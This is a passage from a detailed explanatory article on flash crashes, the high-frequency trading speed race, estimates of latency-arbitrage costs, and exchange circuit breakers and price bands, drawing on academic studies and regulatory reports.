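Suppose the best bid for a share is $50.00 on two exchanges, for 100 shares on each. Exchange A also has bids for 300 shares at $49.80 and 600 at $49.50, while exchange B has bids for 5,000 shares at $49.99. A trader sends a sweep order to sell 1,000 shares to A and an order to sell 100 shares to B. Exchange B fills its 100 at $50.00. Exchange A fills 100 at $50.00, 300 at $49.80 and 600 at $49.50. The price on A has dropped 1 percent, although B still has bids for 5,000 shares at $49.99.

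Golub and colleagues found that 68 percent of the events consisted almost entirely of sweep trades. On 7 October 2008, for example, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell $1.89, or 1.6 percent, in less than 400 milliseconds, and 57 of the 58 trades were sweeps. Another 5 percent of the events came from ordinary orders that exchanges had routed automatically, which exposed the same gap in the rule. The remaining 28 percent fitted neither pattern.

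Johnson had argued that a rule specific to crashes couldn't be responsible, since sharp rises were as common as falls. This counts against one-sided rules, such as restrictions on selling borrowed shares in a falling market, but not against the gap in Regulation NMS, which affects buyers and sellers alike. Golub's evidence shows more clearly how the trades took place than who made them. The sweep label identifies a type of order, and several programs reacting to one another could all have sent sweeps. Golub and colleagues thought high-frequency traders were probably responsible, partly because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders, but a broker can send them on a slow investor's behalf.

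### One large order, or a missing crowd of small ones?

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested Johnson's theory by looking at the steps within each event. The best quote should move in many small steps if programs were provoking one another, but mostly in a single jump if one large order was responsible. They found 5,529 events in companies that belonged to the S&P 500 throughout 2007 and 2008. In 57 percent of the falls and 60 percent of the rises, one jump moved the best quote by at least 0.5 percent. In more than 40 percent of all events, a single jump met the 0.8 percent threshold.

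They concluded that most of these events needed no chain reaction among algorithms, and that a person could have sent the order. The 2008 counts fit this view. Goldman Sachs stock, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 events, while Apple, with a densely filled book, had nine. But the best bid also drops when its owner cancels it, and the data recorded times only to the second, which made cancellations hard to rule out. Golub and colleagues had found that in 38 percent of their events the best displayed quotes didn't trade, probably because their owners had withdrawn them first.

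Later work by Henrichs and colleagues, from the same German research group, put more weight on missing orders. A large order and a thin book are partly the same explanation, because an order is large only relative to the orders waiting to trade with it. Neither explanation requires the crowd of reacting programs in Johnson's model, though cancellations could themselves be reactions.

The two studies from this group give comparable counts if both use a limit of two seconds:

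| Study | Companies | Year | Events | Events per company per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 478 in the S&P 500 | 2007–2008 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 heavily traded | 2014 | 585 | 5.9 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 heavily traded | 2021 | 1,564 | 15.6 |

American Airlines accounts for much of the rise in 2021. Its shares had 444 events on 28 January, when a surge of buying forced people who had bet against certain shares to buy them back. Without that day, the rate is about 11 per company. The samples differ too much to establish a trend, but events this short clearly still happen. Their number also does not follow high-frequency traders' share of US trading, which peaked during the 2008–09 financial crisis.

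Financial worry better predicts when they occur. Financial companies made up 16 percent of Braun's sample but 46 percent of the events, and the number of events rose sharply in autumn 2008. Johnson and colleagues thought the tiny breaks might be related to the slower collapse of the financial system, as small cracks can precede the failure of an aircraft's fuselage. A simpler explanation is that frightened traders post fewer orders and send larger ones.

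In many of these events the price didn't recover, so they were not flash crashes in the usual sense. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40 percent recovered completely within 100 trades, and about 30 percent regained less than a fifth of the move. Henrichs and colleagues found that in 2014 and 2021, too, the first 50 to 100 trades determined whether a price would recover almost fully or only in part. Some of the lasting moves may have been quick adjustments to new information.

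Even a short event made trading more expensive for a while. Golub and colleagues found that the spread across all exchanges widened from 0.24 percent of the price in the minute before the event to 0.58 percent in the minute after.

### The larger crashes since 2010

The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, called the sterling crash of October 2016 "a new data point in what appears to be a series of flash events". Here are the best-known cases, along with two failures inside trading systems.

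| Case | Trigger | Depth | Duration | Trading halt | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the exchange BATS, 23 March 2012 | A software fault at BATS, with sweep orders on Nasdaq | From $15.25 to $0.0002 | 1.5 seconds | None during the fall | BATS withdrew the shares |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty trading software | Over 5 percent, up or down, in 75 stocks | 45 minutes | No market-wide halt | Staff stopped the program |
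| US shares, 23 April 2013 | False news from a hacked account | About 1 percent | A few minutes | None | The news agency and the White House denied the report |
| US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014 | No clear cause | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 points, then rose back | 12 minutes | None | No clear cause |
| US shares, 24 August 2015 | Overnight fall in Chinese shares | Dow down over 6 percent | Minutes to the low, with a partial recovery that morning | Over 1,000, in individual shares and funds | Buyers returned, but the Dow closed 3.6 percent down |
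| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Selling at a quiet hour, with no single cause | Almost 10 percent against the dollar | About 10 minutes for most of the fall and rebound | In futures only | Buyers returned |
| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | US threat of new tariffs on China, then forced sales | Bitcoin over 10 percent, many smaller coins by half or more | Under an hour for the steepest part | None across the exchanges | Forced sales eased, but prices recovered only partly |

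Machines traded fast in all seven cases, but they also did so on the thousands of days when nothing went wrong, so the table can't show that speed causes crashes. It is more useful for comparing how errors were corrected.

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. Yueshen, writing in INSEAD Knowledge, counts the resulting fall in stock prices among the notable flash crashes. Programs and people sold within seconds, but the report was easy to check, and the denial came within minutes. Traders had no such report to check during the sudden moves in Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016. Like market makers in 2010, they looked for a reason and found none.

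Treasury bonds are among the most heavily traded securities in the world, yet in 2014 their prices suddenly rose as yields fell, then dropped back, all within 12 minutes. Staff from five US agencies investigated and found no clear cause. Heavy trading therefore does not guarantee stable prices, and sudden rises can be a danger as well as panic selling.

Knight Capital, one of the largest US market makers, lost control of its software. Staff had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that handled certain customer orders. The eighth still had an old function, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on by mistake. The function kept sending orders after earlier ones had filled the customer's request. According to the SEC, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 trades a second.

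Knight's staff noticed the trouble early but didn't know its source. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old function was still on those servers, and it began sending orders from them too. The firm lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue. Its staff had 45 minutes, far longer than traders had in the final plunge of the May 2010 crash, but not long enough to find out which part was broken.

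Cryptocurrency markets never close, and many customers trade with borrowed money. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) counted 66 falls of more than 3 percent within five minutes in Bitcoin perpetual futures, which never expire, between June 2020 and December 2024. That is more than one a month. The price then regained at least half the loss in 43 of them, while the other 23 looked more like the start of a lasting decline.

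In October 2025, the tariff threat gave traders a real reason to sell. As prices fell, the exchanges closed out customers whose borrowed positions had lost too much, and these forced sales pushed prices down further. The 1987 crash also began with selling for a reason and grew through selling that followed a rule, but in 2025 the exchanges' programs carried out the rule without waiting for anyone to find money or make a phone call.

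*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk, 2026) also gives a hint about who loses in such a crash. It used trading records for five cryptocurrencies up to 12 October 2025 to test two strategies, one that accepts other traders' offers and one that posts its own. The strategies' results diverged in a major flash crash, which the researchers took as support for the theory that those who post offers lose to traders with better information. The trades were simulated, so they don't show what real market makers did.

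### Who buys when prices fall quickly?

Evidence on what market makers did comes from studies of many smaller crashes. Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied extreme price movements, the 0.1% of ten-second intervals in which a share's price moved most. On average, high-frequency traders bought from people selling as the price fell and sold to people buying as it rose. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, the traders switched to trading in the same direction as the price. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that these firms did not appear to cause the extreme movements.

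In *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (2020), Bellia, Christensen and colleagues reached a harsher verdict using different events. They looked for steady falls too persistent to be ordinary noise, even if no single step was large. On 25 June 2013, for example, shares in the French company Technip fell 2.35 percent in 15 minutes, but no ten-second drop all day exceeded 0.25 percent, so a search for extreme ten-second moves would have missed the crash.

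Researchers found 148 such crashes in 2013 among 37 large French shares. The average fall was 1.35 percent over 9.5 minutes, and none set off the exchange's trading safeguards. The trading records classified each trader as a specialist high-frequency firm, an investment bank with high-frequency operations or a slower trader. They also marked orders from designated market makers, which had agreed to post both bids and offers in return for lower fees and small payments.

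Investment banks trading for themselves usually sold first. In the 121 crashes that hit shares separately, the banks' market makers bought during the fall, though not enough to stop it, and lost about €2,800 per crash on average. In the 27 crashes that hit many shares together, they sold instead, and heavily near the end. Market makers at the specialist firms held almost no shares throughout, but helped push prices down by changing their quotes.

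Bellia and colleagues worked out why the market makers' agreement did so little. Absorbing all the selling in an average crash would have earned the market makers about €28 in payments from the exchange, about a hundredth of what the banks' market makers lost. Firms had a much stronger reason to avoid losses than to keep buying, and they could stand back in the worst minutes and still post enough offers over the whole day to qualify.

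Slower traders bought in their place, mostly through limit orders they had left in the book before the fall began. Placing orders in advance lets people take part in a machine-speed market, but it was not reliably profitable. In the crashes that struck many shares, slow customers lost about €3,200 on average, although the margin of error is wide enough that the true average could be zero. In crashes of single shares, slow firms trading for themselves made about €1,400 per crash.

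The price usually regained only part of its loss. By the end of the recovery period, it had regained about a quarter after an isolated crash and a little over a third after a crash in many shares. Bellia and colleagues concluded that the first sellers had relevant information and that later selling pushed the price too low. These crashes were therefore partly real price adjustments, unlike the 2010 fall in Procter & Gamble, which reversed almost entirely.

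The claim that high-frequency traders cause crashes needs qualification. The French regulator classified traders largely by how quickly they canceled orders, so a bank whose staff decided to sell a large holding and used a fast algorithm to do it would count as a high-frequency trader. The investment banks also did 61 percent of all trades, so they were likely to be prominent at the start of any crash. The finding about many shares falling together rests on only two days, and on one of them, 17 April 2013, the French government announced new budget cuts.

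Yet Brogaard and colleagues found the same switch using different data and a different definition. The switch also fits what happened in 2010, when firms held back from buying because they feared bad news they didn't know about. And if forty stocks fall together, buying all of them takes forty times as much money as buying one.

### What speed has changed

A large crash doesn't require trading at machine speed. The Dow's fall in 1987, when people did the trading, was about two and a half times as deep as its 9 percent fall to the low of 6 May 2010. The counts also don't show that crashes lasting minutes or hours have become more frequent. Gao and Mizrach's figures suggest they have become less frequent, although the rules and the market changed as trading got faster.

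Events that last less than a second are new. A broker on a trading floor could not have sold Goldman Sachs down 1.6 percent in 400 milliseconds, because shouting a price takes longer than that. But much of this speed comes from exchanges filling orders instantly, and would exist even if every trader made decisions slowly. The work of Golub and of Braun suggests that instant order filling explains more of the very short events than trading programs reacting to one another.

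The clearest change is that crashes have become shorter, which is better for some people than for others. An investor who did nothing in May 1962 worried for three days, while one who did nothing in May 2010 might not have heard about the crash until it was over. But in 1962 a person could read about the fall in Tuesday's newspaper, think about it and still buy before prices had fully recovered. In 2010, buyers had to be watching and have money ready. In a crash lasting 400 milliseconds, only people with trading programs or orders already in place can buy.

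The main evidence that speed makes the worst days worse is how fast firms behave when many shares fall together. Two studies support this argument, but neither can show whether slower market makers would have stayed in the market. NYSE specialists had stronger obligations in 1987, and the market still fell by more than a fifth.

Speed also makes software errors more expensive. Knight's program made 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes and lost about $10 million a minute. A clerk in 1962 could have misread an instruction and bought the wrong shares for just as long, but would have made far fewer trades.

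## Why do trading firms race for microseconds, and who pays?

In a crash, each firm that stops buying protects itself, but together the firms make the fall worse. Speed can also lead to a shared loss on ordinary days, even when each firm's decisions are sensible. Trading firms spend heavily to react slightly sooner than one another, and some economists argue that investors pay for this through slightly worse prices. The cost on any one trade is too small to notice, and for years researchers could only guess at the total.

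### From 16 milliseconds to 8

The E-mini trades on computers near Chicago, while SPY and most other US shares trade on computers in New Jersey. A price change in one place often means that a price in the other is out of date, and whoever gets the new information there first can trade against people who don't have it yet.

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a fiber-optic cable between the two areas. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, puts its cost at $300 million. Older cables followed railway lines and went around mountains, but this one ran almost straight. According to Budish and colleagues, it cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable was soon obsolete because light travels nearly 50% faster through air than through glass. Within a few years, firms sending signals by microwave between towers had cut the round trip to 8.1 milliseconds.

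The two sets of computers are a little under 1,200 kilometers apart in a straight line, so light needs almost 8 milliseconds to go there and back. Once their routes were nearly straight, firms looked for ways to save time at either end. They rent space beside the exchange's computers, buy data directly from the exchange instead of using the slower public feed, and build their trading rules into the circuits of a chip, which reacts faster than software. Some have leased rooftops next to exchanges for their antennas.

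By 2021, firms that had once measured their speed in milliseconds were using microseconds, or millionths of a second, and sometimes billionths. There were also reports that year of satellite links between markets on different continents. In September 2026, Aldridge still treated the race as a basic feature of continuous trading. Firms seldom publish what they spend on the race, so the best evidence of its size comes from exchange records, the most detailed of which are from 2015.

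### How public news turns into a profit

Economists had long known that market makers lose money to better-informed traders. Budish and colleagues asked what happens when everyone has the same information.

Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share that everyone agrees is worth $50.00. One of them, the market maker, offers to buy one share at $49.99 and to sell one at $50.01. Then a public signal, such as a jump in the E-mini, raises the share's value to $50.10. All ten firms receive the signal at the same instant. The market maker tries to cancel its offer at $50.01, which is now stale, and the other nine firms each send an order to buy at that price.

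The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The market maker is as fast and as well informed as everyone else, but its message has only a one in ten chance of arriving first. The rest of the time, a rival snipes it by paying $50.01 for a share worth $50.10, and the market maker loses 9 cents.

Budish and colleagues blame the race on exchanges' practice of processing messages one at a time in order of arrival, and they propose batch auctions instead. Exchanges inherited this practice from human trading, when nobody could tell which of two people had shouted a microsecond earlier, but computers can detect that difference, so one order always comes first.

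### What sniping adds to the spread

A market maker has to earn back what it loses to snipers, and it can only earn it from investors. Let *a* be the number of investors who arrive each second, each of whom buys or sells one share and pays *h*, half the spread. Let *b* be the number of jumps per second in the share's value, *J* the size of each jump in cents, and *N* the number of firms. The market maker's profit per second is

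a·h − b·(J − h)·(N − 1)/N

The first part is what investors pay. The second is the loss of J − h on each jump, which the market maker avoids only in the one race out of N that it wins. Each sniper also wins one race in N, and earns

b·(J − h)/N

Any firm can take either role. If market making paid better, snipers would start posting offers of their own at slightly better prices, and h would fall. If sniping paid better, market makers would give up and h would rise. The spread settles where the two roles pay the same, which gives

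a·h = b·(J − h)

If jumps vary in size, J − h becomes the average amount by which a jump exceeds h, with smaller jumps counted as zero.

If one investor arrives per second and 10-cent jumps occur at a rate of 0.1 per second, then h = 0.1 × (10 − h), so 1.1h = 1 and h is about 0.91 cents. The table shows how h changes with market conditions.

| Investors per second | Jumps per second | Size of jump | Half-spread h |
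|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 cents | 0.91 cents |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 cents | 0.48 cents |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 cents | 1.67 cents |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 cents | 1.82 cents |

Sniping costs investors the most in shares that few people trade and whose value jumps often. The market maker in this model has no staff to pay, no risk from holding shares and no better-informed customers, so h comes entirely from sniping. A real spread also has to cover those costs.

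N drops out of the final equation, which does not include the firms' speed either. If all ten firms halve their reaction times, each still wins one race in ten, and h is still 0.91 cents.

Sniping also makes the order book thinner. Suppose the market maker offers a second share on each side, but only one investor in ten wants two shares. A sniper will take both shares at every jump, while investors trade the extra share only once every ten seconds on average. The market maker then breaks even on that share when 0.1h = 0.1 × (10 − h), so h must be 5 cents instead of 0.91. Budish and colleagues also concluded that sniping makes markets thinner than they need to be. A thin book works reasonably well for small investors but badly for large sellers.

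### Why no firm can stop

Investors in the example pay a total of 0.91 cents a second, which equals the prize for sniping (0.1 jumps a second times 9.09 cents). Ten firms would each get about 0.09 cents a second, whichever role they took. If being fast enough to compete costs a firm 0.05 cents a second, all ten make a profit and others will want to join. Firms keep entering until there are about 18 of them and each spends as much on speed as it earns. The 0.91 cents that investors pay each second then goes entirely on cables, chips and engineers.

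The firms would gain by agreeing to stay slow, but none of them could trust the others to do it. Aldridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. The table below uses the example's numbers for two firms, with the fastest equipment costing 0.30 cents a second. Each cell gives your own profit per second.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
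|---|---|---|
| You stay slow | 0.45 cents | 0 |
| You buy speed | 0.61 cents | 0.15 cents |

If you and your rival are equally slow, you split the prize. If only you are fast, you can cancel before your rival snipes you, snipe your rival whenever it posts an offer, and keep the whole prize less the cost of the equipment. You do better by buying speed whatever your rival does. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both buy it and each end up with 0.15 cents instead of 0.45.

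Investors pay 0.91 cents a second in all four cases. If the firms agreed to a truce, they would lay fewer cables and save money, but investors would save nothing. Two slow firms would still race each other, so the spread would stay the same.

### Shorter windows, same prize

If the model is right, faster firms should close price gaps sooner without making them less profitable. Budish and colleagues tested this on E-mini and SPY prices from 2005 to 2011. They counted an opportunity whenever the two prices differed by more than the spread.

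The drop in the typical gap from 97 milliseconds to 7 comes from this comparison. The two prices also came to move together over shorter intervals. The economist John Cochrane notes on his blog, The Grumpy Economist (2014), that in the researchers' data, price changes over a tenth of a second were uncorrelated in 2005 but had a correlation of about 0.5 by 2011. The profit per opportunity hardly changed, however, and the number of opportunities depended on how much the market was moving, with no sign that competition had reduced it. The researchers valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

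Cochrane warned against reading too much into the constant profit. It essentially measures how wide the price gaps are, however long they last, so it doesn't show what anybody earned. A firm might collect the same few dollars per contract as in 2005 and spend all of it on microwave towers. The model predicts this, but quotes and trades alone can't confirm it because they don't include the firms' costs.

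The study covers one famous arbitrage over seven years. It gives good reason to think that competition doesn't reduce the total profit available from that arbitrage, but very little idea of how much profit all such arbitrages offer together.

### Counting races in London

Measuring the total was hard because ordinary market data leave out the firms that lose a race. An exchange's public record contains every order that joined the book, every cancellation and every trade. If a firm tries to snipe an offer and arrives too late, the book doesn't change and the attempt isn't recorded, so a race looks like a single ordinary trade.

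*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, uses the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days from August to October 2015. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain the data. The roughly 2.2 billion messages include the exchange's replies to firms whose orders or cancellations came too late.

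The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price and on the same side, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The attempts also had to be practically simultaneous. The researchers set the time window by adding the time the exchange took to process and report the first message, usually about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they saw from any firm, 29 microseconds. They capped the window at 500 microseconds. A second message that arrived within it couldn't be a response to the first, so both firms must have been responding to something else.

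These are the results for the 100 largest companies, except that the winning margins and the average prize are for all 350.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
| Total time spent in races, per share per day | 0.043 seconds |
| Share of trading volume | 22 percent |
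| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82 percent |

More than a fifth of the trading in these shares took place in a twenty-fifth of a second per day. In about 4 percent of races, the firm whose message reached the exchange slightly later won because its message went through a quicker entry point.

The same six firms accounted for most of the wins and most of the losses in the races, as you would expect if the fastest firms are closely matched and chance decides between them. The model is less accurate about market makers. If a typical race had about three equally fast participants, a market maker would cancel its offer in time about a third of the time, but in London this happened in only about a tenth of races. Many of the offers belonged to participants who were too slow to compete. The top six firms took about 80 percent of the volume traded in races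 and had posted about 42 percent of it, so on balance they were taking from everyone else.

Slower traders post offers despite this because they would otherwise have to accept somebody else's price and pay the spread. A pension fund that needs to buy shares anyway may prefer to post a bid and be sniped now and then. The model predicts the same spread when slower traders post offers, because the h that makes fast firms indifferent between the two roles is also the h at which a slow market maker, sniped at every jump, breaks even.

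### What it costs, and how sure the figure is

Aquilina and colleagues expressed the cost of races as a tax on trading. Race profits came to 0.53 basis points (0.0053 percent) of the volume traded outside races. At that rate, an investor buying £10,000 of shares would pay about 53 pence, and a fund trading £1 billion a year would pay about £53,000. The average spread in the data was just over 3 basis points, so removing the tax would cut the cost of trading by about 17 percent.

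Price moves against market makers after trades in races also accounted for about a third of the effective spread. That figure is larger than 17 percent because a sniped market maker still collects its half-spread, h, on the trade. If the price moves by J, the market maker loses J − h.

For all UK shares, the prize was about £60 million a year. The researchers estimated $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide, ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. Their estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing and trading volumes surge, was $7 billion. None of these figures includes futures, currencies or bonds.

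The UK figures deserve more confidence than the global one. In London, the tax stayed at roughly the same share of volume from day to day, even though the nine weeks included 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply around the world. But the global estimate extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to New York, Tokyo and Shanghai, where trading rules differ. The race has also changed since then, and firms may now find more or fewer stale offers.

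Defining a race by a window of three milliseconds instead of a fraction of one would also put 44 percent of volume in races, but a longer window makes it more likely that firms are reacting to one another. About a fifth of races lost money for the winner, judged by the price a second later. Some of these may have been sound trades followed by bad luck, but others may not have been the sure profits that the model describes.

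The 17 percent figure is a hypothetical estimate that assumes market makers would pass their savings on to investors and that whatever replaced the race would have no costs of its own. Budish, who co-wrote both the model and this study, is the best-known advocate of the batch auctions that would end the race. But the data came from a regulator, and the researchers explained their definitions in enough detail for anyone with similar records to test different ones.

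The researchers acknowledge that hardly anyone saving for retirement needs to worry about half a basis point. A lobbyist for high-frequency traders had called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, and the writer Michael Lewis had called the market rigged. The researchers think their figures partly support both views, because the sums are tiny for each trade but large for the handful of firms that collect them.

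### The case for the fast firms

Trading has become much cheaper since high-frequency traders arrived, which is a good answer to the charge that they make it expensive. Jones's 2013 research review, *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, found that liquidity had steadily improved over a decade in which high-frequency trading increased sharply. The main theoretical reason is that a program can stand between buyers and sellers at a lower cost than a person can.

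Jones added that the two trends might have had separate causes. Computers became cheaper over the same decade, exchanges began to compete for business, and in 2001 US shares started trading in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. The best evidence that automation itself helped comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began updating its quotes automatically, for some shares earlier than for others. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld compared the groups and found that algorithmic trading increased and spreads narrowed in large companies' shares as the change reached them. The effect was unclear for smaller companies.

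Speed can also protect market makers. One who can cancel a stale offer quickly loses less to snipers and can quote a narrower spread. This holds when market makers become faster than everyone else, but if the snipers buy the same equipment, the market maker again wins one race in N.

The findings on cheaper trading and on sniping are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compared markets with more automation to markets with less. Aquilina and colleagues compared an automated market that rewards the first message with an equally automated hypothetical one that doesn't. Investors can be much better off than they were with human dealers and still pay about a fifth more than they need to.

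Aquilina and colleagues note that trading costs fell mostly from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, before firms were counting microseconds. If each round of the race had brought investors large savings, costs should have kept falling quickly after that, so the timing also suggests that the savings were small. But the spread on a US share could not go below one cent in those years, which left little room for it to fall further in the most heavily traded shares.

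Defenders also claim that fast trading makes prices adjust sooner, and Brogaard and colleagues' work on temporary price errors supports them. The value of this depends on how much sooner. Seconds matter, since Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the broken link between the E-mini and SPY in May 2010 cost the fund at least $98.6 million, about as much as a year of races in UK shares. Cutting the delay from 97 milliseconds to 7 is a smaller gain, though it might benefit a trader hedging one market in the other. It is hard to think of anyone who makes a better decision because a price was right 10 microseconds earlier.

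A firm's reward for speed doesn't shrink in the same way, because it gets the full 9 cents whether it wins by 10 microseconds or by a second. Hayek defended arbitrageurs because they profit by moving prices to where they should be. The winner of a race in London does this, but the losers would have done it a few microseconds later, so the winner earns most of its profit for beating them.

### Who could end it?

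Spreading trading over many exchanges gives snipers more opportunities. In 2021, US shares traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. A market maker who posts the same offer in five places has five stale offers to cancel when the price moves, and any of them can be sniped. In *Trading in Fragmented Markets*, Baldauf and Mollner (2020) weighed this against the lower fees that result from competition between exchanges. They estimated a model from order records for one Australian security, which traded on two exchanges, and predicted that its spread would be 23 percent lower if it traded on only one. The prediction covers only that security, and a single exchange might well raise its fees over time by more than their model allows.

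Exchanges also profit from the race. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) argued in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* that US exchanges compete so hard for trades that they earn almost nothing from trading fees. They make their money instead by selling fast data feeds and space beside their computers, which racing firms have to buy to keep up with each other. An exchange that stopped rewarding the first message would give its customers less reason to pay for either. The change would benefit investors everywhere by lowering spreads, but the exchange that made it might lose money, particularly if it was already large and sold a lot of these services.

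## Do trading halts help?

Exchanges have little reason to end the race for speed, but they do have rules, called circuit breakers, that slow trading when prices move too far. Circuit breakers have no effect on an ordinary day. In a crash, they pause automated trading while people check whether prices make sense. But nobody can sell during a halt, and people who see one coming may hurry to sell before it starts.

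### Five seconds in the E-mini

The Stop Logic system that paused the E-mini on 6 May 2010 checks for stop-loss orders that are about to trigger one another. Terrence Duffy, then CME Group's executive chairman, described the sequence to senators two weeks after the crash (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

Just before the pause, the E-mini traded a little under 1,070. Several sellers pushed it down to 1,062, where a stop-loss order for 150 contracts was triggered. That sale pushed the price to 1,060.25 and triggered more stop-loss orders, which filled down to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts was triggered there and pushed the price to 1,056. The next sales would have pushed the price more than six points below 1,062, so the system paused trading. Sales of about 1,100 contracts had moved the price 12.75 points in half a second.

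During the pause, the exchange accepts orders but doesn't match them. Traders can enter, change and cancel limit orders but not market orders, so anyone who wants to sell has to name a price. The exchange then reopens at a price based on the orders it has collected. On 6 May that price was 1,056.75, three price steps above the last trade.

CME has since added broader triggers. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, the exchange also pauses a contract that moves a set distance within a set time, whether or not stop-loss orders are involved. If the contract is a leading share-index future, the exchange pauses the related futures and options too.

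### What happens to a $50 share

Stocks had no such pause in May 2010. That June, the SEC (2010) approved a rule requiring all exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. The rule at first covered only S&P 500 companies. By October, Berman reported, it had halted trading in about a dozen stocks, and the industry broadly agreed on a replacement that would let prices recover on their own where possible.

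The replacement, called limit up-limit down (LULD), began in 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. It bars trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The LULD Plan, which exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator run together, sets the band at 5 percent for large companies and 10 percent for most others.

| Rule | Price at which it acts | What happens |
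|---|---|---|
| 2010 pause | $45.00 | Trading stops for five minutes |
| Price band, large company | $47.50 | No trades below $47.50, then a five-minute pause if sellers are still waiting after 15 seconds |
| Price band, large company, last 25 minutes of the day | $45.00 | The same, at $45.00 |
| Price band, smaller company | $45.00 | The same, at $45.00 |

If the lowest offer to sell the large company's shares drops to $47.50, buyers have 15 seconds to take every share offered at that price. If they do, or if the sellers cancel their offers, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares the pause, which it can extend by five minutes. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* describes an auction that reopens trading in the share after the pause.

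The bands prevent a bad trade, whereas the 2010 pause began only after one had happened. They also make stub quotes harmless, since a one-cent bid for a $50 share is far outside the band. But the automatic pause starts only if sellers lower their offers to the edge of the band. If buyers withdraw while sellers still ask $49, the share doesn't trade, and the listing exchange has to decide whether to call a pause.

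Neither rule stops a slow slide. If trades come at an even rate, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago, so a share has to fall by nearly 2 percent a minute to reach a 5 percent band. The 2010 pause also required a fall of 2 percent a minute. Under either rule, a $50 share that lost 50 cents a minute would reach $40 after 20 minutes without a pause. A share that tracked the E-mini on 6 May would have been 3 to 4 percent below its average at the low, still inside the band. The bands would have stopped Procter & Gamble at about $58, far above its low of $39.37, but they would not have interrupted the fall in the market as a whole.

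Berman expected price bands to make clearly erroneous trades much less likely. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared the bands with the 2010 pause and found no reduction in such trades, measured by cancellations. Under the bands, pauses became rarer in large companies' shares but more frequent in smaller companies'. Because the study compared two kinds of halt, it doesn't show how either performs against having none.

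### Stopping everything

The US adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, they were meant to give people more information in extreme markets and a better chance to assess it. They halted trading only once before 2020, in October 1997, when the triggers were still fixed point drops in the Dow. Regulators then changed the triggers to falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell almost 10 percent, but Duffy explained that by that time of day only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading.

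Under the current rule, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither fall stops trading after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day at any time. People's Pundit Daily (2020) reported that the three index levels for 12 March 2020 were 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10.

The S&P 500 fell more than 8 percent below its previous close on 6 May 2010, so today's halt rule would have stopped trading at about 2:45 and restarted it at about 3:00. This would have prevented nearly all the sales at a penny a share. But most prices had recovered by 3:00 without a halt, and a halt would also have prevented the trades that investors made at sensible prices in those minutes. Nobody knows how the reopening would have gone.

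### Funds that nobody could price

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products, mostly index funds.

That morning the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares the funds held. As in 2010, arbitrageurs had to guess what the funds were worth, and Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said some funds seemed to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

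The delayed openings can't explain everything. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share opened on time. And 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts that morning, though they traded under the same rules.

The 1,058 halts affected only 327 products, an average of more than three each, so many funds must have reopened after five minutes and soon stopped again. The bands may have contributed, because they limit rises as well as falls and so can slow the recovery of a price that is too low. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $50 but panicked sellers had opened it at $35. Large funds had a 10 percent band in the first 15 minutes of the day, according to NYSE's *Volatility Mechanisms*, so buyers could not pay more than $38.50. Anyone willing to pay more had to wait for the average to rise or for another pause and auction.

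### When one market stops and another doesn't

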